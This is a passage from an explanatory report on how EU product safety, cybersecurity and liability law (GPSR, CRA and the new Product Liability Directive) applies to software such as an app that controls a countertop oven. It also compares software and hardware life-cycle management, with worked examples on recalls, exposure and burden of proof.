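Reverse engineering shows what the app does on the phone but not what the server does, so the authority depends on the firm's records for the server. From 11 December 2027, Article 53 of the CRA will give authorities access to the internal data they need to assess how a manufacturer designs, develops and maintains a product, provided they give reasons for the request.

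Member states may also let an authority charge the firm for its tests if the product turns out not to comply.

### Who has to prove what

The GPSR has no general rule on the burden of proof, but an authority that orders a recall must state its exact grounds. It must normally give the firm at least ten working days to comment first, though in urgent cases it can act immediately and hear the firm afterwards. The firm can challenge the order in a national court. In effect, the authority has to show why it considers the app dangerous, although the precautionary principle allows it to act before the scientific evidence is complete.

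A firm that has no risk analysis is in breach of Article 9, and the authority can penalise that breach without showing that the app could hurt anyone.

Records also matter when the firm and the authority disagree about a test. Suppose the authority reports that an unprepared oven started twice in 200 attempts. If the firm has recorded its build numbers and firmware versions, it may be able to show that the authority used an oven the app does not support. Otherwise, it can only deny the result. Authorities must take due account of reports from accredited assessment bodies, but this duty does not cover the firm's own 300 trials, so the authority may want to repeat them.

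### Penalties

Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches of the GPSR. The Commission had proposed a maximum fine of at least 4% of a company's annual turnover in the countries concerned. The final Article 44 requires only that penalties be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, so the fine for the same missing file can be much higher in one country than in another.

The CRA sets maximum fines for the whole EU:

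| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever amount is higher |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity requirements, or the manufacturer's main duties and reporting duties | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Various other duties, including those on the form and content of technical documentation | €10 million or 2% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to an authority or notified body | €5 million or 1% |

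For a firm with a turnover of €1 million, 2.5% of turnover is €25,000, but the maximum fine is still €15 million. An actual fine should be far lower, because authorities must consider the firm's size and the gravity of the breach. Under Article 71 of the CRA, the article on penalties applies only from 11 December 2027. Read literally, this means the reporting duties carry no CRA fines for their first fifteen months.

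### How often anyone looks

Authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, according to Ashton. At that rate, a country with Ireland's population of about 5.4 million would check roughly 550 products a year, from bicycles to face cream. The published figures don't show how many were software.

The large coordinated checks mostly cover physical goods and their labels. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports on a check of nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products. The authorities looked for details such as the name of the responsible person in the EU, and 42% of the listings lacked some of the required information. This kind of check doesn't test how software behaves, so an app that starts an oven by itself could still pass.

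In 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four major marketplaces. Ashton reports that 84% of the products tested in laboratories were dangerous. The authorities had deliberately chosen products with a high risk of non-compliance, so the figure can't be generalised to all consumer products.

Customs officers, who made only 82 checks per million imports in 2024, cannot stop a downloaded app at the border at all.

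### What the new liability directive changes

An authority can make a firm correct its app, but it does not award damages to the injured person. Compensation falls under the new Product Liability Directive, which holds manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. EUR-Lex lists the measures that states have notified, but a notified measure may cover only part of the directive, so there will be no reliable count of the states that have finished until after the deadline. Claimants generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so courts in a state that is late will apply the existing law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

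Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's foreseeable use, the effect of connected products, any ability the product has to learn after release, and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. It also considers any recall, but a recall does not prove that a particular customer's copy was defective.

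Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A company has to pay if a user develops depression and can show that a defect in its companion chatbot caused it, but loneliness without a diagnosed condition is not enough. This standard is narrower than the idea of well-being in the GPSR's preamble, and causation will be hard to prove while the research on chatbots remains so uncertain.

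A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control. According to the preamble, installation is outside the manufacturer's control if it supplies a safety update and the owner does not install it.

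The directive does not itself require updates, and it does not link liability to the CRA's support period. A firm that stops patching its app in 2036 may still be able to update it, and a claimant could argue that this ability amounts to control. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The maker of a companion chatbot therefore has a reason to keep its file longer than the GPSR requires.

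### Disclosure and presumptions

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Most users of an app would find this nearly impossible, since the code and the logs belong to the manufacturer. Article 9 therefore allows a claimant with a plausible case to ask the court to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

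Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product is defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties because the case is technically complex, they need only show that a defect is likely. The same applies to the causal link. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

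### One burn, with and without a file

Suppose a mother downloads version 4.2 of the oven app in 2027. That November, she taps "off" from a supermarket. Two hours later the oven is still on, and her four-year-old son burns his hand on the door. She has the hospital's report and remembers that her phone showed "off", but she has no screenshot. She claims €20,000 on her son's behalf.

Suppose the firm has kept a sound technical file. When the court orders disclosure, the firm produces its risk analysis, test results and server logs. The logs show that the command reached the server but the oven never confirmed it, so the app should have shown that it was still waiting. The firm tested this display on 14 phone models, but the claimant's is not among them.

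An expert repeats the test on the claimant's model. If the app wrongly shows "off", the claimant has proved the defect, and the firm will probably have to pay despite its careful work. The file may even help her, because the expert can use the failed run on an earlier build to decide where to look. If the app correctly shows "waiting for oven" in repeated tests, the firm has a good chance of winning.

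Without a file, the firm has no risk analysis or test results, and its server has overwritten the logs. The mother asks the court to presume a defect because the firm disclosed nothing. The firm can reply that it cannot disclose documents that never existed, since the duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal.

She then argues that the firm breached the GPSR by not analysing the risks. The firm answers that this is a paperwork rule, not one intended to protect a child from burns. I think her argument is stronger for the duty to analyse risks, which is meant to prevent injuries, than for the duty to keep a file. This argument would fail if the Court of Justice decided that the GPSR does not cover standalone apps, but she would still have a claim under the liability directive, which expressly covers software.

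She can also rely on an obvious malfunction if the judge believes that her phone showed "off", or argue that the missing records make proof excessively difficult. Complaints from other customers would be further evidence of a defect. If any of these arguments succeeds, the firm has to disprove the defect with almost no evidence.

| | The app really showed "off" | The app showed "waiting for oven" |
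|---|---|---|
| Sound file | The firm probably pays | The firm probably wins |
| No file | The firm probably pays | The firm may well pay |

The file makes most difference when the app worked correctly.

A firm can comply with safety rules and still be liable. It has a defence if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, but that would apply here only if the law had required the app to show "off" too early. Following a voluntary standard such as IEC 62304 does not establish this defence. Another defence, which some member states may exclude, applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A fault that could be found by testing a fifteenth phone is unlikely to qualify. An "at your own risk" clause in the app's terms of use does not affect the claim.

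The family may be able to sue the oven's maker as well. If the maker worked with the firm on remote start, it probably consented to the connection. Merely making a connection technically possible does not make the maker responsible for the app. If both companies are liable for the same damage, the family can claim the full amount from either.

### The planned European Product Act

The Commission wants to revise the Market Surveillance Regulation and the New Legislative Framework together in a European Product Act. In September, *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026) gave 6 October 2026 as the proposal date. The details reported then come from a leaked draft, so the Commission's final text may differ. Parliament and the Council also have to agree, and the EU's timetable gives them until the end of 2027.

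*Online shopping shake-up* (Tanti, 2026) summarises the draft that Euronews obtained. For every imported product, a business established in the EU would be legally responsible if the product broke the rules. Marketplaces would have to check that each product has a digital product passport (an electronic record of its identity and compliance) or another record that identifies the manufacturer. They would also have to remove illegal products and keep them from reappearing, and could become liable if they failed. A fee on imports would help pay for inspections.

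The checklist in *Towards the EU Product Act* (2026), from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), calls for extending liability to marketplaces. BEUC argues that someone in the EU should always be liable, even when no manufacturer, importer or representative can be found. In July, it and 87 other organisations made a similar demand in a *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* (2026). If this applied to app stores, users would have someone to sue when a foreign developer disappears. But a store cannot examine the server code behind every app, so it might check little more than names and documents.

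The technology industry also complains about enforcement. In *The European Product Act*, written for the trade association Orgalim, Mondaca Gherardelli (2026) says that market surveillance is "still not working as it should". Her colleague Boledi (2026) attributes the problem to how the rules interact and how authorities enforce them, not to a lack of rules. According to Ashton, Orgalim and the employers' group BusinessEurope support an EU market surveillance authority, provided it does not take over all the work of national authorities.

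France has called for a central EU authority, but Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden are more cautious. In their *Non-paper of FI, NL, PT, SE on the upcoming European Product Act* (2026), they ask the Commission to justify such an authority's mission, mandate and financing first. They also want to move the GPSR's general rules into the new act and extend the digital passport to all products.

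For software, their most useful request is for clear rules on products that change after sale, including which parts a manufacturer must reassess. Such rules would affect the oven firm every few weeks. The Commission has scheduled its evaluation of the current Market Surveillance Regulation for the end of 2026, after the planned date of the proposal, so it chose its remedies before it had finished assessing the problems.

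## Comparing software with hardware life-cycle management

Much of the vocabulary of EU product law, such as batches, series and recalls, comes from manufacturing. Manufacturers of physical goods use these ideas in life-cycle management, which means controlling a product from design to disposal. Software firms can use some of the same methods, but others address problems that do not arise with software.

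### The life of an oven

The maker of the countertop oven works through seven stages:

1. **Design release.** Engineers finish the drawings and the parts list, and a named person approves them. After that, nobody may change them informally.
2. **Prototype and type testing.** A laboratory tests a few ovens, for example by running them with a blocked vent. The results count for every oven built to the same design.
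3. **Production control.** Materials and machines vary, so inspectors check incoming parts, measure samples from the line and run an electrical safety test on each finished oven.
4. **Batch traceability.** Each oven gets a serial number, and the factory records which batches of heating elements and relays went into it.
5. **Engineering change orders.** If the thermostat supplier closes, an engineer proposes a replacement. Colleagues assess its effect on safety, decide which tests to repeat and set the serial number from which the change applies.
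6. **Spare parts.** The maker stocks elements and door seals for repairs, and checks that new parts fit old ovens.
7. **Wear-out and disposal.** Seals harden, relays begin to stick, and the owner eventually takes the oven to a recycling centre.

| Hardware stage | Software counterpart | Difference that matters for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Design release | Approved code and settings for one build | A new build may follow in three weeks |
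| Type testing | Tests on the release build | The results may not hold for the next build |
| Production control | Building, signing and uploading the app | Copying adds almost no variation, but a wrong build reaches everyone |
| Batch traceability | Version numbers, bill of materials, installation records | Everyone with the same version has the same faults |
| Engineering change order | Impact analysis and approval of an update | The change also reaches products already in people's homes |
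| Spare parts | Patches | A spare part restores the original product, while a patch alters it |
| Wear-out | Changes in phones, libraries and servers | The app can fail although its code is the same |
| Disposal | Deleting accounts and pairings, closing the server | The previous owner of a second-hand oven may still be able to start it |

### Identical copies in a changing world

Adding a second relay makes an oven safer because two relays rarely wear out at the same moment, but adding a second copy of a program does not protect against a software fault, because both copies contain it. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 39 seconds after the flight sequence began. Its guidance software tried to convert a number too large for a 16-bit format, and the unit shut down. The backup unit could not take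 over because it ran identical software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

The faulty Ariane 5 code came from Ariane 4, a rocket with different requirements. It failed because engineers had moved it to an environment where its assumptions no longer held, not because it had deteriorated. An app can fail in the same way on the same phone if a new operating system starts to delay its alerts. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) accounts for this kind of ageing by letting manufacturers consider the availability of the operating environment when they set a support period.

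Software is much cheaper to correct than hardware. To fix an oven, the maker has to pay for a part and perhaps a technician's visit, while a software update costs almost nothing per phone. However, an update can also introduce a new fault at the same low cost. Manufacturers usually review an expensive change to factory tools carefully because of its price. Software firms don't have that financial pressure, so they have to require a careful review themselves.

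### From sampling batches to controlling versions

Suppose 2% of the heating elements in a batch of 5,000 have a bad weld. An inspector who tests 50 of them has a 36% chance of finding no bad welds. Testing 150 reduces that chance to about 5%.

Testing 150 copies of one build on identical phones would reveal little more than testing one. The firm can check that the copies match by comparing their digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's contents. App stores may package an app differently for different phones, so the firm may need a fingerprint for each package.

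A matching fingerprint proves that two files are the same, but not that either came from the approved code. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes adding a cryptographic proof during the official build. An auditor could then verify which source code and tools produced an installed program without access to the firm's build system. For a small firm, a protected build server and a good log are a more realistic start.

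Copies of the same software vary far less than the combinations of software and equipment in which they run. If households use 14 phone models, three versions of the app and four versions of the oven's firmware, there are 168 possible combinations, and a new server release affects all of them. Configuration control means recording the exact version of every part of the system and restricting who may change it. After the Ariane 5 failure, the investigators recommended configuration control for all critical software.

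Article 9(4) of the EU's GPSR requires procedures that keep products "produced in series" safe. For an app, this most naturally refers to the process that turns approved code into a release. Article 13(14) of the CRA is similar, but also requires manufacturers to take account of changes in the development process, the design and the standards they use.

### What makers of medical software found

Medical-device regulators have applied hardware procedures to software for years. Granlund, Mikkonen and Stirbu (2021) identified five mismatches between those procedures and software in *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment*. They drew on their own industry experience, not a survey, and wrote before the current Medical Device Regulation fully applied.

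An outside assessor must approve design changes that could affect an approved device's safety or performance. A 2014 guide that assessors widely follow treats only a few kinds of software change as minor, such as extra languages, cosmetic changes and corrections of errors that pose no safety risk. A developer can therefore fix a harmless bug quickly but may have to wait for approval to add a safety feature.

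A device must limit the risk from a single fault. For electrical equipment, an engineer can disconnect a wire and see what happens. The Medical Device Regulation extends the idea to software but does not define "single fault". Granlund and colleagues suggest that the overall risk should stay acceptable if any one safety-related feature fails. The oven passes this test for unwanted starts. If the app sends a wrong command, the button check blocks it, and if the button check fails, there is no harm unless the app also sends a wrong command.

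Cloud services cause a different difficulty because the provider controls the ready-made cloud components. The manufacturer still has to document them and ensure that they stay the same after it has validated the device.

Every change that an AI system learns would need approval if it affects clinical performance. According to one account based on experience, EU regulators preferred manufacturers to switch off learning before release.

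ISO 13485, the quality-system standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to have a procedure for transferring a design to manufacturing and to control the work environment. Software needs no factory, and developers can write it in an ordinary office. Manufacturers may declare some requirements inapplicable, but the paper found no guidance on when an assessor should agree.

| Mismatch | GPSR | CRA |
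|---|---|---|
| Design changes | Does not recur, since nobody outside the firm approves changes | Resolved for self-assessed products; recurs under type examination |
| Single faults | No such rule | No such rule |
| Cloud services | Recurs, because the text does not explain how far to assess rented services | Partly resolved by rules on the manufacturer's remote processing and on care with third-party components |
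| Learning after release | Recurs, because assessors must consider it but have no procedure for learned changes | Partly resolved by guidance on changes the manufacturer foresaw, but only for cybersecurity |
| Factory-style quality rules | Recurs mildly in the rules on series production and labels | Mostly resolved, because the preamble explains what production means for software |

The GPSR fits software poorly in two further ways. It treats a recall as the return of a product, and it dates each unit separately. The CRA also provides for recalls, so the first problem remains. The European Commission's draft CRA guidance avoids the second for downloaded software by giving all copies of a version the same date.

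### Have the mismatches gone away?

According to *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024), a paper on medical software, the rules can accommodate changes to hardware, but professionals still do not fully agree on what makes a software change "substantial". *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) calls re-approval slow and extremely expensive, and describes a backlog caused by a shortage of suitable assessors. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that the Medical Device Regulation still does not explicitly distinguish AI that adapts. *The AMPEL Platform* (2026), a paper on software that hospitals develop for their own use, cites a Commission proposal to simplify the regulation.

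One remedy is a predetermined change control plan, which the US Food and Drug Administration already accepts. The manufacturer describes its future changes and how it will test them, and the regulator approves the plan along with the device. This resembles an engineering change order signed in advance. It suits planned retraining of a model better than unforeseen changes.

There is also a cultural problem, because software developers now see regulatory staff as slowing them down, while regulatory staff see developers as undisciplined. *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2024) traces this to hardware-driven products with yearly releases, for which a board could approve each change on paper. *From Backlog Items to Security Guidance* (2026) describes a similar result in other industries, where firms that handle security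 compliance separately from development end up with checks that block the release. Both papers favour making compliance part of everyday development. The oven firm could do this by asking about hazards when it plans a feature.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, has the same problem as type testing. *SoK* (2026) notes that an evaluation can take months, by which time a product with weekly releases has changed. Assessors could instead certify the process that produces the builds, or a small core that rarely changes, but the paper finds that neither idea is ready for use. The CRA has a similar problem because, as *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) observes, it requires a product's conformity to be assessed once, when the product is placed on the market, and again only after a substantial modification. Its continuing duties to handle vulnerabilities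 and update the risk assessment fill part of the gap.

A stable core is practical for the oven today. The button check is short and seldom needs to change, so its test results stay valid much longer than the app's.

### A faulty batch and a faulty release

Suppose a factory builds 5,000 ovens, each with a heating element from a supplier that has weak welds and can overheat. Also suppose that a new version of the app can send a start command that nobody gave. This version is on 200,000 phones, two in each of 100,000 households whose ovens have no button check. The correction rates below are assumptions, and the count starts when the companies discover the defects.

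| | Heating element | App release |
|---|---|---|
| Devices affected | 5,000 ovens | 200,000 phones |
| How the company traces them | Serial numbers and factory records | Version numbers reported to the server |
| Remedy | Replace the element | Install an update |
| Corrected after 7 days | 5% | 80% |
| Corrected after 90 days | 40% | 95% |
| Corrected after a year | 60% | 98% |
| Still faulty after a year | 2,000 ovens | 4,000 phones |
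| Exposure over the year | 1.0 million oven-days | 4.8 million phone-days |

Exposure is the number of faulty devices multiplied by the days they remain faulty. If corrections proceed at a steady pace between the dates in the table, the calculation uses the average number of faulty devices in each period:

Ovens: 7 × 4,875 + 83 × 3,875 + 275 × 2,500 ≈ 1.04 million

Phones: 7 × 120,000 + 83 × 25,000 + 275 × 7,000 = 4.84 million

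The release affects 40 times as many devices as the batch but causes less than five times the exposure, because phones update so quickly. Even so, the release's 98% correction rate leaves more faulty devices than the batch's 60% rate. The phone figures also slightly understate the remaining risk. After 90 days, 5% of phones still have the fault, but if each belongs to a different household, 10% of the ovens are at risk.

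Harm depends on how likely each defect is to cause a fire, as well as on exposure. If a weak element is about five times as likely to cause a fire on a given day as a faulty phone, the two defects cause roughly the same number of fires. The weld may also get worse with use, so the last 2,000 ovens could become the most dangerous. The code on the last 4,000 phones stays the same, but a particular date or a phone update could trigger the fault on many of them at once.

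Unlike the factory, the app firm can make the server reject start commands from the faulty version and can release updates in stages. If the block takes 12 hours to put in place, the exposure is 100,000 phone-days, about a tenth of the figure for the ovens. A staged release in effect creates a batch, so a fault discovered when 1% of phones have the update affects 2,000 phones, fewer than the number of ovens with bad elements.

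The GPSR requires only some of the records needed to trace the ovens. A manufacturer must be able to name the supplier of a component, but it can identify its product by type alone, and no general rule requires it to link each batch of elements to particular ovens. Without that link, the manufacturer might have to recall all 100,000 ovens to find 5,000. Article 18 allows the Commission to impose stricter traceability requirements, including for components, on product groups likely to present a serious risk.

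Tracing the phones is easier as long as they contact the server.

### Which hardware practices to borrow

The engineering change order carries over to software almost unchanged. It still needs a named approver, a safety assessment and a list of tests to repeat, but a build number can replace the serial number that marks where the change begins. Supplier control also carries over. Makers of electronic parts often announce a last date for orders, and a software firm should ask its cloud provider and the suppliers of its most important libraries for similar notice.

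Other hardware practices need adapting for software. Type testing has to cover the builds and combinations that people use. Production control means protecting the build system, because an intruder there could alter every copy at once. Old software versions can help people with old phones, just as spare parts help people with old ovens, but they may bring back old faults. The CRA lets manufacturers keep public archives of earlier versions if they clearly warn users about the risks of unsupported software.

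Software testers have no reason to sample identical copies or to run hundreds of them to screen out weak units. A long run can still reveal a fault that builds up slowly, such as a program using up the phone's memory, but one copy is usually enough to find it.

### When the device and the app age at different rates

An oven that lasts eight years may outlast two phones and receive commands from about 140 releases of the app, while its own firmware may hardly change. The firm therefore has to test new software with old ovens, including worn ones. If a relay sticks, the oven can accept an "off" command and keep heating, so the app should check the measured temperature as well as the oven's reply.

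Software can also make hardware wear out sooner. Suppose an oven's relay lasts for 100,000 switching operations and the oven runs for an hour a day. If the relay switches every two minutes, it lasts about nine years. A firmware update that holds the temperature more precisely by switching every 30 seconds reduces this to just over two years. Tests of the new code on a new oven would show the better temperature control but not the shorter relay life.

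Updating the device itself can be difficult. *Effects of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on Industrial Equipment Manufacturing Companies* (Risto, Sethi and Katara, 2025) surveyed 12 companies, seven of which make equipment such as cranes and lifts. The companies found managing security updates among the hardest practices. Many machines need a complete new software image instead of a small patch, connect to a network only occasionally, and have users who are not qualified to install updates. The sample was small and mostly from Northern Europe, but consumer products can have similar connection problems, as some owners of connected ovens never connect them to Wi-Fi.

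*When Continuous Delivery Is Not an Option* (2025), an interview study, describes stricter conditions in factories and power plants, where software updates often depend on hardware updates, and engineers and outside auditors have to check each installation on site. The company studied aims to automate building and in-house testing but does not expect to release software to customers frequently. An oven maker could take the same approach to firmware that controls heating, and update only the recipe screen frequently.

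The law may treat the device and the app as one product or two. Under the European Commission's draft CRA guidance, software that a device needs for its intended functions is part of the device, even if the owner downloads it separately. One example is a fitness wearable whose maker supplies the app that displays its measurements. The countertop oven works from its own controls and another company supplies its app, so the oven and the app are probably separate products with separate support periods.

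A household that buys the oven new in 2032 may expect to use it until 2040. If support for the app ends in 2036, remote control may become unsafe or stop working halfway through the oven's life. The two companies can prevent this by agreeing to support the app for eight years after the last oven is sold. If they cannot agree, the oven's packaging should state when support ends, so that buyers know before they pay.
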